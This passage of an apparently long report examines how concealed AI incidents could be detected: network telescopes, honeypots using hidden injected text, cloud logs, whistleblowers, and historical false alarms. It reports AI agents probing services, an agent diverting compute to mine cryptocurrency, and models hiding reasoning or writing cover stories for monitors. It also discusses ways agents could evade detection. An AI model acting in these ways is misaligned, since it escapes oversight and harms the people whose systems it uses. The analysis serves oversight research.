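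The consequences were nevertheless minor. The volunteers found no evidence that the agents had got past Amap's main defences or into Alibaba's internal systems, and most attempts returned nothing useful. In one that worked, a web-reading service supplied a stored copy of the page for Chengdu Zoo, which showed that 71% of Amap's users go to the north gate.

It is unclear whether Tencent concealed the incident. Some people at the company knew about it by 14 October, because they had carried out an internal review by then. Nobody outside the company knows whether they had noticed anything before the preliminary report. The agents stopped four days after that report, perhaps because Tencent intervened or because the tests were over. On the German wiki, visits from OpenAI's addresses just before the agents there stopped helped to answer the same question, but the volunteers have not described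 any similar visits from Tencent.

News reports from the following days mention no response from the Chinese authorities, and Alibaba declined to comment. Chinese media, including the state-owned Beijing News, covered the story in detail, so censors evidently let it through. They had little reason to block it, since a private company had made a fairly harmless mistake. They might treat an accident in a military laboratory very differently.

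### Network telescopes

The volunteers found Tencent's agents because they happened to be studying a service that the agents used. A more systematic detector is a network telescope, a block of internet addresses that no computer uses, connected to equipment that records whatever arrives. Nobody has a good reason to send anything to these addresses. Most of the traffic comes from programs trying addresses at random in search of vulnerable computers, from misconfigured computers, and from attacked computers replying to forged return addresses.

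For many years the best-known telescope, at the University of California, San Diego, had a block containing 1/256 of all addresses in IPv4, the older and still common numbering system. A program that picks an address at random has a 255/256 chance of missing that block. If it sends 1,000 probes this way, the telescope has a 1 − (255/256)^1000, or about 98%, chance of receiving at least one. With 100 probes the chance falls to 32%, and with ten it is under 4%. In 2019 the owner of the block sold a quarter of it to Amazon. A telescope using all of the rest would have about a 95% chance of receiving at least one of 1,000 probes.

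The Slammer worm, a self-copying program that spread on 25 January 2003, was close to ideal for this method because each copy sent itself to random addresses as fast as its host's connection allowed. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) calculated, partly from telescope data, that the number of infected computers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000. An average copy sent about 4,000 probes a second, so a telescope covering 1/256 of internet addresses would have received about 16 a second from each infected computer.

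Even Slammer did not choose its targets entirely at random. Because of a mistake in its random number generator, some copies never tried certain addresses, and a telescope monitoring only those addresses would have missed those copies. The telescopes recorded which computers were infected but not who had released the worm, and investigators never identified its author.

A network telescope records traffic sent to unused addresses, so it receives nothing from an AI agent that visits chosen websites. Tencent's agents went to Amap, urlquery and a few other services, all at known addresses, and could have made a million such visits without contacting an unused address. OpenAI's agents on the German wiki also went to a known address. A telescope would be useful if an agent wrote and released a program like Slammer, but the telescope's operators would see an ordinary worm and have no reason to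 suspect an AI. Telescopes also receive less traffic under IPv6, the newer addressing system, because random probing hardly ever finds a computer there and attackers have less reason to try it.

### Decoy servers and website logs

A honeypot is a decoy computer that looks vulnerable and records what intruders do. Like a network telescope, it has no legitimate visitors, but it also replies to intruders, so researchers can test how they react. An ordinary attack script runs through its commands whatever the reply. A person can understand an unexpected reply but needs time to read it and type. An AI agent may follow an instruction hidden in the reply within a second or two.

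Reworr and Volkov (2024) used both signs in *LLM Agent Honeypot*. In about three months, their decoys recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts, of which they classed eight as possible AI agents. These could all be false positives, since a test that wrongly flagged one script in a million would flag about eight in this much traffic. The results also date from before agents were in wide use.

The hidden text that Swarmchasers added to its report worked in much the same way. Human readers could not see it, and an ordinary program that copies web pages would not have written to ask for data about a zoo. The replies in fluent Chinese are much stronger evidence of AI agents than a fast response to one command. But a developer can train its agents to ignore instructions on web pages, and the test would miss those agents. Someone using an AI assistant to read the page might also look like a stray agent.

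Operators of ordinary websites have less information. Their logs usually contain a visitor's address, the time, the page requested and the browser's name, which any program can fake. An agent that controls a real browser may look much like a person. The volunteers recognised Tencent's agents mainly by a pattern across many visits: repeated requests about the same place within a short time, with frequent changes of method. A script usually repeats the method it was given, and few people would make that much effort to learn about a zoo entrance. On a busy site, someone would have to look for this pattern to find it, and an agent that succeeded on its first attempt would not produce it.

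Outsiders can also search for the tools directly. The Shadowserver Foundation's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) describes daily scans of the internet for 15 kinds of software that let language models attack computers with little human help. The scans find copies exposed to the public internet, but an operator can hide a copy behind a firewall. Finding an exposed copy also does not reveal whether anyone has used it or for what.

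### What cloud providers can see

Most of the addresses in these logs belong to cloud companies, which know much more about their customers than the website's owner does. Microsoft, for example, could have looked up the customer behind the Azure addresses on the German wiki. A provider has the customer's name and payment details, and knows which machines and how many chips they rented and for how long. It can also see how much data the customer sent and to which addresses.

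Encryption hides the contents of most of this traffic. A provider may see that a customer's machine has contacted a hospital's server 10,000 times, but not whether it was booking appointments or guessing passwords. Some chips also encrypt data while processing it, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. Contracts and privacy laws limit when a provider may inspect a customer's files. If the customer is a reseller, the provider may not know who is using the machines.

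An episode at Alibaba shows that a provider's network records can reveal suspicious activity without identifying its cause. *Let It Flow*, a paper by Alibaba researchers from the end of 2025, describes the training of an AI agent called ROME. The company's cloud firewall, which monitors traffic in and out, raised alerts about the training servers. The researchers first assumed that someone had broken in or that a setting was wrong, but the alerts recurred at irregular times over several training runs. By comparing those times with their training records, the researchers found that the agent had caused the traffic. Among other things, it had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, which none of its tasks required.

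The firewall alerts were enough to detect that something was wrong, but the researchers needed the training records, which Alibaba also had, to discover that an AI agent was responsible. If ROME's developer had been renting the servers from another company, the provider would have had the alerts and the developer the training records, and each might have found an innocent explanation for what it saw. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in this position in July, until they compared the stolen credentials. ROME is also not a case of outside detection, because Alibaba's cloud raised the alerts and its researchers published them. Tencent was likewise both the cloud provider and the customer, so no independent provider was monitoring its agents.

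Several proposals would give cloud providers a formal role. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers should keep records of large AI customers, check some of what those customers tell regulators, and help enforce the rules. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could be used for cyberattacks.

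Such a rule would help investigators identify the customer behind an address, unless the customer used a shell company. But a report that someone is training a large model would not show whether the model later broke into a hospital. To detect accidents, providers would have to keep traffic records for months and tell victims when a customer's machines appear to be attacking them. Providers might resist, because reporting customers is bad for business and ordinary security testing can look like an attack. Those that also develop AI would sometimes have to report themselves.

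### When a state owns the data centre, the cloud and the network

A government that runs its own data centre can keep its logs secret, but it does not control records abroad. If its AI agents visit foreign websites, they leave entries in those sites' logs, and their traffic crosses cables and equipment that foreign companies operate.

*The QTFY Hunt*, a blog post by the pseudonymous security writer theclu5ter, gives an example from espionage. QTFY, a group that reportedly supplied hacking services to Chinese intelligence and the army, sent its traffic through an ordinary commercial relay service in China. Security software on individual computers could not distinguish this traffic from that of the service's other customers. Analysts picked out the small, targeted campaign using records from the internet's backbone, the main links between networks. A single blog post is weak support for the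 details, but the method is plausible, because hackers can hide what data they are sending and who sent it, but cannot hide from the backbone that data is moving. Few outsiders have access to such records, which belong mostly to telecommunications companies and intelligence agencies that may not share what they learn.

Foreigners might also notice if a government disconnected a network after an accident. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti et al., 2011) shows that when Egypt cut itself off from the internet in January 2011, the stray traffic from infected Egyptian computers to the San Diego telescope fell sharply. Networks also announce publicly which addresses they can reach, so volunteers can see when a block of addresses disappears. The gap would be a reason to ask questions, as it was when radiation stations stopped sending data after Nyonoksa. But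 a broken cable or a power cut could produce the same gap, and a government could avoid leaving a gap by disconnecting only the machines involved.

Tencent's agents would have been much harder to find if they had stayed inside China's network. They were trying to reach a Chinese website from a Chinese company's servers, and foreigners found out because the agents used public services that neither Tencent nor Alibaba controlled. A state laboratory could block those services. If it also kept its agents off the internet, an accident like ROME's would appear only in the laboratory's firewall logs, and only an insider could reveal it.

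## Employees who disclose AI incidents

If an AI model disabled the software that monitors it and engineers restored the software the same afternoon, nothing would be visible outside the company. Perhaps a few dozen people could read the records of the incident. Outsiders would learn what happened only if the company announced it or one of those people disclosed it.

In other industries, employees are an important source of information about concealed incidents. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, cites figures showing that whistleblowers surface 40% of fraud and internal audits only 16.5%. These figures can only cover detected fraud, and an AI accident may be harder to recognise than a false invoice. The guide is also advocacy, since Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which helps insiders find lawyers.

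### Where an employee can go

An employee can first report an incident to a manager or through an internal channel. The people who receive the report may be able to stop a dangerous test within minutes, but they may also be the ones who decided to say nothing about the incident. Even under OpenAI's reporting framework, overruled employees can appeal only to the company's own leaders.

A regulator can demand the original records if the law allows it, but it needs specialists who can understand them. California, for example, exempts employees' reports from public records requests, so the public may still hear nothing. Members of Congress can ask questions in public, but they may learn little from the answers, as OpenAI's reply to Ryan and Casar shows.

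Journalists can publish within days and keep a source's name secret, but readers then have to trust the journalist's judgement. An employee can also approach someone abroad, as Wang Shuping did when she took a secret report to an American diplomat. A foreign contact is beyond the employer's reach, but a government that treats AI as a strategic technology may see the conversation as spying.

### From an open letter to unnamed sources

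In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and that whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The letter focused more on the obstacles to speaking out than on any particular accident.

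Since then, many insiders have spoken anonymously. AIWI has summarised 16 anonymous disclosures from March 2025 to February 2026, six of them about OpenAI and five about Elon Musk's company xAI. Several concern staffing and policy, such as a claim that the time spent on safety tests of flagship models had fallen from months to days. AIWI worked from public reports and did not ask the companies to confirm them.

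Reuters' anonymous sources on the German wiki were unusual because readers could check part of their account against the wiki's public logs.

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X, under his own name, that he was resigning from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads the company's alignment science team. He replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

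Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested. This is good evidence that he was sincere. But the posts Huamani quotes are about the companies' priorities and what AI will soon be able to do, and outsiders cannot check these claims against any record. Even so, LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a report that the resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan safety bill in the Senate.

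The broadest account so far is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which the news site Axios published in November. It drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some insiders wanted to stop training new ones. The sources also said that these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

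With so many sources, one resentful employee is unlikely to have invented the debate. The companies' replies also fit the account, and neither company disputed that employees were worried. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow more work on security.

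The article is much weaker evidence of any particular incident. The sources do not say which model hid its reasoning, when, or what it was doing. Researchers may have set up an experiment to provoke deception, or a model may have deceived them during ordinary work. California's reporting law treats these cases differently, so a regulator could not tell from the article whether a company had failed to report something. The number of sources also matters less if most of them heard about the same few tests from colleagues.

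When an incident has left no trace outside the company, an insider's account is most needed but also hardest to check. Leaked documents are weaker evidence than Wang's blood samples in Henan, which a laboratory could retest. Anyone could fake a transcript of a model's reasoning, so an investigator would need the company's original records to authenticate one. An official with the power to demand those records can therefore do more with a tip than a journalist can.

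### Thirty whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looks for patterns in how people decide to speak out. Its 30 cases were drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American charity. They date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri spent 1.5 to 3 hours on a typical case, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 details about the person, the wrongdoing and what happened afterwards.

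| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Moral motive, at least in part | At least 87% |
| Grudge | At least 33% |
| Financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |

The lower figure in each range counts only the known cases, and the upper figure adds cases where the evidence was unclear. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported outside it. At least two thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which is fast for a fraud that lasts several years but slow for an escaped AI agent.

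Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers. The SEC, the American financial regulator, gives them 10% to 30% of the penalty that results from their tip. Beri and Baker suggest a larger share for AI, because employees may be giving up very well-paid careers. But the reward must stay below the penalty, or a company and an employee could agree to break the law, pay the fine, collect the larger reward and split the difference.

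Few people in the sample had a financial motive, but only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, so this is weak evidence about whether rewards work. The evidence for rewards comes mainly from experiments and the SEC's record. A reward that is a share of a penalty would do nothing when a company may lawfully stay silent, as OpenAI could in the United States about the German wiki, because there would be no penalty.

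The sample has serious limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. All 30 people eventually got their information out, so the study cannot show how often insiders try and fail, or never try, and it gives no estimate of the chance that an employee will expose a concealed accident. Famous cases are also likely to differ from others. Anonymous whistleblowers make less memorable stories, which probably explains why so few in the sample sought anonymity. The sample may also overstate the rate of retaliation, because a dismissal or a death threat helps to make a case famous.

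The finding on motives also calls for some caution, because people who expose wrongdoing have good reason to describe themselves as principled. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case and considering colleagues who had kept quiet. An earlier study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, all of whom stood to gain money, also found that their main motives were integrity, justice and altruism.

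AIWI's review of six named whistleblowers from technology companies has the same selection problem. It found that every case had some effect on the company, but AIWI would have been less likely to notice a disclosure that changed nothing.

### Whom the law protects

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected AI employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The OpenAI staff who found in July that agents had taken over a failed server might not have been covered if their job was only to keep servers running.

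To be protected under California's Act, the employee must also be reporting a catastrophic danger (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage), unless the company has broken the Act itself. Ganz and Koch point out that the Act counts only catastrophes with certain causes. New York's AI law has no whistleblower provision, but the state's general employment law protects people who report dangers to public health and safety. An employee in New York may therefore have better protection than one in California.

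The EU's AI Office opened a reporting channel for insiders in November 2025, but legal protection for the people who used it was not due to begin until 2 August 2026, under the EU's general Whistleblowing Directive. The directive requires whoever receives a report to acknowledge it within seven days and give a substantive answer within three months. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example when the danger is imminent.

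The directive protects reports of breaches of EU law, so it may not cover reports of some of the most important accidents. For example, a company may not break any rule by staying silent about an internal prototype. An employee in San Francisco can still write to the AI Office, but European law would offer little help if their American employer then fired them.

The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. The Republican Chuck Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, and it went to committee the same day. LegisLetter's page tracking the bill, *S. 1792*, listed no further action by 5 June 2026. Later that month, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August,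 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to adopt and improve the proposals.

The proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. They could report to regulators, law enforcement or any member of Congress. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and then go to court to seek reinstatement, damages and double their lost wages. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that employees could not sign these rights away in an employment contract. Congress gave nuclear workers their own whistleblower protection in 1978.

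This would be a clear improvement for someone who had seen the June alert at OpenAI and feared an attack on another company. It might not have helped an employee who wanted to disclose the messages on the German wiki, because agents sharing answers about cashiers' wages are hardly a substantial danger, even though such minor incidents are often early warnings.

Congress could also remove existing protections. A bipartisan draft House bill from June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

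Even a good whistleblower law leaves some pressure on employees to stay silent. The median pay of Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity, according to self-reported figures cited by Ganz and Koch. Courts may award lost shares, but most whistleblower laws do not mention them. Foreign employees who lose their jobs may also lose their visas and have to leave the country before a court hears their case.

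Retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had a few weeks earlier objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Ganz and Koch propose that an employee should only have to show that a disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The employer would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

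### Reasons to keep employees quiet

The records of an AI accident may contain legitimate secrets, such as training methods that competitors would pay a great deal to know, or a way of breaking into computers that criminals or foreign governments could copy. A confidential report to a regulator is less likely to expose these secrets than a newspaper article, which is a reasonable argument for protecting employees more strongly when they report to a regulator than when they go to the press. However, if the report stays confidential, victims and other developers may never hear about the accident.

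Employees can also be wrong. Someone who sees only part of an investigation may mistake a planned test for an accident. At least a third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had a grudge, which is a reason to look for other evidence but does not make a report false. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little damage if investigators reject them, but rejecting them takes staff. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker cite criticism that it has only 30 to 50 people to read its tips.

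Security scares give companies another reason to restrict what employees can see. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in a conference room. Officials said the engineer was trying to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology (ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026)). Researchers quickly called for tighter controls on employees' access (DiMolfetta and Croxton's *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (2026)).

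Such controls make sense against thieves and spies, but they also reduce the number of people who could notice an accident and make it easier to identify whoever discloses one. A leak from a log that 500 people can read is hard to trace, but if only six can read it, each knows they will be a suspect. AIWI writes that OpenAI had already built a tool that searched internal messages and email to find out which employees had access to leaked information.

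### Inside a secret state programme

Secrecy laws have not stopped every leak. Six of Beri and Baker's 30 cases came from the intelligence world, three of them from the NSA. The legal consequences varied. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, told the New York Times about secret wiretapping, and prosecutors never charged him. Chelsea Manning gave military and diplomatic files to WikiLeaks, and Reality Winner sent a classified report to The Intercept, a news site. Both tried to stay anonymous, and both went to prison under the Espionage Act. Manning was sentenced to 35 years and served about seven, and Winner was sentenced to more than five.

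An engineer in a secret American AI programme would face the same law. Reporting to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee would be safer than going to the press, but those officials could not publish classified details either. The government might therefore learn about an accident in its own laboratory while the public and other countries did not.

Some company secrets may also become state secrets. Tucker (2026) reported in August, in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, that the administration and AI companies were secretly working on safety measures. If officials classified an accident at a private company, an employee who talked about it might go to prison rather than just lose their job.

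An employee in an authoritarian country cannot rely on independent courts or a free press at home. Jiang Yanyong's letter about SARS reached the public only through foreign journalists, and hundreds of people had seen the patients it described. A military AI laboratory could limit knowledge of an accident to a handful of staff, monitor their messages and forbid them to travel. Medvedev and Alibek did not speak publicly until they had left the Soviet Union, years after the accidents they described. If an AI accident were disclosed that late, other countries could not protect themselves from its immediate effects.

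Beri and Baker suggest an international whistleblower programme to make it riskier for a country to secretly break an AI agreement. They also propose that the United States offer visas to foreign informants. This would help informants who could leave, but their government might still be able to punish relatives who stayed behind. It could also dismiss the informants as paid agents, especially if they had received a large reward.

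The country that received the information would have to decide whether to publish it. If only eight people were in the room during the accident, publishing even its date might identify the informant.

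## False alarms and wrong attributions

A government that receives a report of a concealed accident abroad must first decide whether the report is true. It may believe a false alarm or blame the wrong party for a real event. False alarms are hard to avoid because concealed disasters are rare, and even when a detector of rare events is good, most of its alarms are false.

### Why one alarm is weak evidence

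Suppose one site in 1,000 hides a dangerous event, and a detector flags 90% of these sites but also 1% of the others. Among 100,000 sites, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 that hide an event and wrongly flag 999 of the other 99,900. Only about 8% of its 1,089 alarms would be real.

Now suppose another detector, equally good but working in a different way, checks the 1,089 flagged sites. It raises an alarm at 81 of the 90 sites that hide an event and at about ten of the others. A site that both detectors flag therefore has about an 89% chance of hiding an event. If the other detector raises no alarm, the chance falls to just under 1%.

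The 89% figure holds only if the detectors make their mistakes independently. A newspaper that copies the original report will repeat all 1,089 alarms, true and false alike, so the chance that an alarm is real stays at 8% however many newspapers print it. Partial dependence lowers the figure nearly as much. If whatever fooled one detector has a 50% chance of fooling the second, two alarms mean only a 14% chance of a real event.

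The chance that an alarm is real also depends heavily on how common hidden events are. If one site in 100 hides something, there is a 48% chance that a single alarm is real, but if only one in 10,000 does, the chance is below 1%. Seismologists can estimate from past records how many tremors are explosions. Nobody has a comparable figure for concealed AI incidents, so an analyst cannot confidently turn an alarm about one into a probability. The same problem applied to the eight possible AI agents among eight million attacks on decoy servers.

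### Two thousand deaths at Chernobyl

On 29 April 1986, the day after the Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl accident, the news agency UPI (1986) quoted a woman in Kiev with contacts among hospital and rescue officials. She said by telephone that 80 people had died immediately and about 2,000 on the way to hospitals. UPI called her account unconfirmed and printed a denial from the hospital she had named. Soviet radio reported two deaths.

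Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Secrecy Blamed for Exaggerated American Reports on Chernobyl Disaster* reports that the Associated Press, a rival agency, did not use the higher number. But Kenneth Adelman, the head of the American arms control agency, made it more credible by telling a Senate committee that the Soviet figure was "preposterous". Another official said privately that Adelman had no special information. Meanwhile, American intelligence officials had told a government task force that there was no reason to dismiss the Soviet count.

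Other reports seemed to support the woman's account. The Los Angeles Times' *2nd Meltdown Suspected* cites a Senate source who said that American intelligence put casualties at 2,000 to 3,000, but this estimate included the injured. The woman had also said that the dead were buried at Pirogov, a village where radioactive waste usually went. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit 197 Injuries, Claim Crisis Is Controlled* cites another Ukrainian, who had heard from engineer friends that 15,000 dead lay in a nuclear waste site called Pyrhove. The names are so similar that both people had probably heard the same rumour with different death tolls.

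Nobody issued a clear correction at the time. UPI's foreign editor still thought 2,000 deaths plausible after the Soviet authorities released more information. In notes later added to its story, UPI said the figure had never been confirmed and cited a World Health Organization count of 30 people killed at the site as an immediate result of the accident. The Soviet figure of two was much closer to the truth, but it came from a government that had just hidden the accident for more than two days.

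A false report of a meltdown in another Chernobyl reactor disappeared much faster. A Pentagon official told reporters on 30 April that satellite photographs suggested a second meltdown, and Pentagon officials began to soften the claim the same day. Newspapers still put the story on their front pages on 1 May, then dropped it.

### A tremor under the Kara Sea

On 16 August 1997, seismometers recorded a small tremor in the Russian Arctic. The United States had been watching the nuclear test site on the island of Novaya Zemlya, where satellite photographs showed workers lowering equipment into the ground. Two days later the CIA sent policymakers a classified alert that Russia had probably carried out a nuclear test, which would have broken its promise to abide by the test-ban treaty.

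Smith (1997), in *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*, reconstructs the mistake. About an hour after the tremor, computers at a monitoring centre in Arlington, Virginia, placed it more than 60 miles from the island. A committee of specialists then discarded the signals from Russia and Sweden because it thought the instruments there were poorly calibrated, and concluded that the tremor was probably at sea but could have been at the test site. The alert left out this uncertainty and gave the coordinates of an old test on the island instead of the most likely position offshore. Intelligence officials could not explain how this happened.

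The analysts thought they had two pieces of evidence of a nuclear test. The ground had shaken, and Russia was conducting weapons experiments on the island, though it said that these involved no nuclear fission. Both pieces of evidence were real, but they were not independent, because the preparations on the island affected how analysts interpreted the tremor. A senior Pentagon official thought the preparations had left the intelligence agencies "spring-loaded" to see a test.

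Coincidences of this kind are also bound to happen among so many tremors. The worldwide monitoring network then under construction was to sort through about 20,000 seismic disturbances a year. If analysts mistook 1% of them for secret tests, they would raise 200 false alarms a year.

Correcting the mistake took much longer than making it. Norwegian scientists told the Pentagon on 21 August that the tremor was offshore, and the CIA's committee accepted this in early September. But in mid-October an official at the National Security Council still said that it was "more likely than not explosive". On 4 November, 80 days after the tremor, the CIA's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997) reported an outside panel's finding that the tremor was almost certainly not nuclear and had nothing to do with the work on the island. The panel could not say for certain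 whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. The Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) points out that the location had strongly suggested an earthquake from early on. According to the Federation of American Scientists, seismologists in the United States, Britain, Norway and Canada largely agreed that it was one.

### The Illinois water pump

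In November 2011 a pump failed at a small water utility near Springfield, Illinois. A repairman checked the logs of the utility's control system and found that someone had logged in from a Russian internet address in June. On 10 November the state's terrorism and intelligence centre circulated a report that an intruder had switched the system on and off until the pump burned out. A security consultant obtained the report and passed details to journalists, and dozens of stories followed. Some said a hacker had destroyed American infrastructure for the first time.

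The supposed hacker was Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. He had been on a family holiday in Russia when the utility rang and asked him to look at some data. Zetter (2011) explains in *Comedy of Errors Led to False ‘Water-Pump Hack’ Report* that his username was in the log next to the Russian IP address. The investigators assumed that someone had stolen his password, and nobody at the intelligence centre rang him to ask.

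ICS-CERT, the federal team responsible for industrial control system security, heard about the report on 16 November and sent people to the site. A week later, its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) said that the team and the FBI had found no evidence of an intrusion. Mimlitz said that the logs showed signs of an ordinary electrical or mechanical fault.

Base rates alone should have made the intelligence centre cautious, because pumps often burn out and nobody had yet confirmed that a hacker had destroyed one in the United States. The login was also five months old, and the logs contained no sign that anyone had switched the system on and off.

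### Olympic Destroyer: evidence made to mislead

Unlike Mimlitz, who had left his trail by accident, the people behind Olympic Destroyer left a false one on purpose. This malicious program disrupted the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, just before the opening ceremony on 9 February 2018. It shut down display screens and Wi-Fi and took the website offline, so visitors could not print their tickets.

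Security companies soon found connections to several countries. According to Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, Cisco's researchers saw similarities to two earlier attacks, NotPetya and BadRabbit, while Intezer found links to Chinese groups. Others noticed code like that of Lazarus, a group widely believed to be North Korean. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) did not name a culprit. It warned five days after the attack that such a mixture of clues might be a deliberate deception.

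Kaspersky, a Russian security company, then found what looked like proof against Lazarus. Windows programs often contain a "Rich header", a hidden record of the tools used to build them. The record in the part of Olympic Destroyer that erased files exactly matched those in known Lazarus programs and no other file Kaspersky had. But some of the company's researchers doubted this evidence because the attack did not fit the group's habits. Lazarus protected its programs with passwords of 30 or more characters, whereas Olympic Destroyer used "123". North Korea also had little reason to sabotage a ceremony that Kim Jong Un's sister was attending. When the researchers compared the record with the code by hand, they found that the code could not have come from the tools listed and that someone had copied the record from a Lazarus program.

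The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced in October 2020 that six officers of Russian military intelligence had been charged over this and other attacks. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the indictment accuses them of writing the code to look like the work of Lazarus. If the charges are right, the Washington Post, quoting two anonymous officials, had identified the culprits within weeks, while the evidence that anyone could check was still misleading. Kaspersky had dismissed such articles because readers could not verify them.

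The case also shows why different analysts do not necessarily provide independent evidence. Three companies noticed resemblances to Lazarus, but they were all examining the same program, which its makers had designed to look like Lazarus's work.

Forging an AI agent's messages would take less skill than forging a Rich header, because anyone can imitate the messages from the German wiki. A government trying to frame a rival could also rent servers from the right cloud company so that the network addresses matched. An investigator can check the date of a suspicious message and ask the supposed developer for its logs.

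### Hospital car parks in Wuhan

In June 2020, researchers in Boston suggested that COVID-19 might have been spreading in Wuhan since late summer 2019, months before the first known cases. In *Analysis of hospital traffic and search engine data in Wuhan China*, Nsoesie, Rader and colleagues (2020) counted vehicles outside six hospitals in satellite images from January 2018 to April 2020. A smoothed curve through 140 counts rose steeply from August 2019 and peaked in December. Searches for "diarrhea" on Baidu, China's main search engine, also rose from August. The researchers acknowledged that they could not confirm a link to the virus, but American television covered the study on 8 June, and Donald Trump tweeted a report about it.

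Critics found problems with the vehicle counts, which the researchers had not published in full. BBC News' *Coronavirus* (2020) compared two of the images released to the media. In the October 2018 image, tall buildings hid part of one hospital's car park, but the October 2019 image was taken from a different angle and showed the same spaces. An analyst would have counted more cars in the later image even if the number of cars had not changed. Another hospital had an underground car park, which satellite images could not show.

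In *Comment on “Analysis of hospital traffic and search engine data”*, Chen, Du and colleagues extracted the counts from the published graph and redrew the curve. One hospital had only seven counts in more than two years. The smoothing method estimates each point from the nearest 40% of the data, or about 56 counts. The images were so sparse that these covered roughly a year, far too long to date a change to a particular month. When Chen and colleagues used 30% of the data, two earlier peaks appeared, which made the one in late 2019 much less remarkable. With 80%, the late 2019 peak disappeared. The original curve also began to fall at the start of December 2019, although the lockdown that emptied the car parks did not begin until 23 January.

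The search data were no stronger. The researchers had used a Chinese phrase that means "symptom of diarrhoea". BBC News found that searches for the more common word "diarrhoea" fell over the same months. Rader replied that the researchers had chosen the phrase because it best matched confirmed cases of COVID-19. That weakens the evidence, because the best match among several phrases may be a coincidence. Chen and colleagues also found that searches for the phrase had risen more across China than in Wuhan.

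A virologist told the Science Media Centre that the obvious test would have been to compare Wuhan with other cities. The researchers did count cars at a market and two railway stations in Wuhan, but did not explain in detail how these counts supported their conclusion. The criticism shows that the car counts and searches are not good evidence that the virus was in Wuhan that August, but it does not prove that the virus was absent.

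### Sick children in northern China

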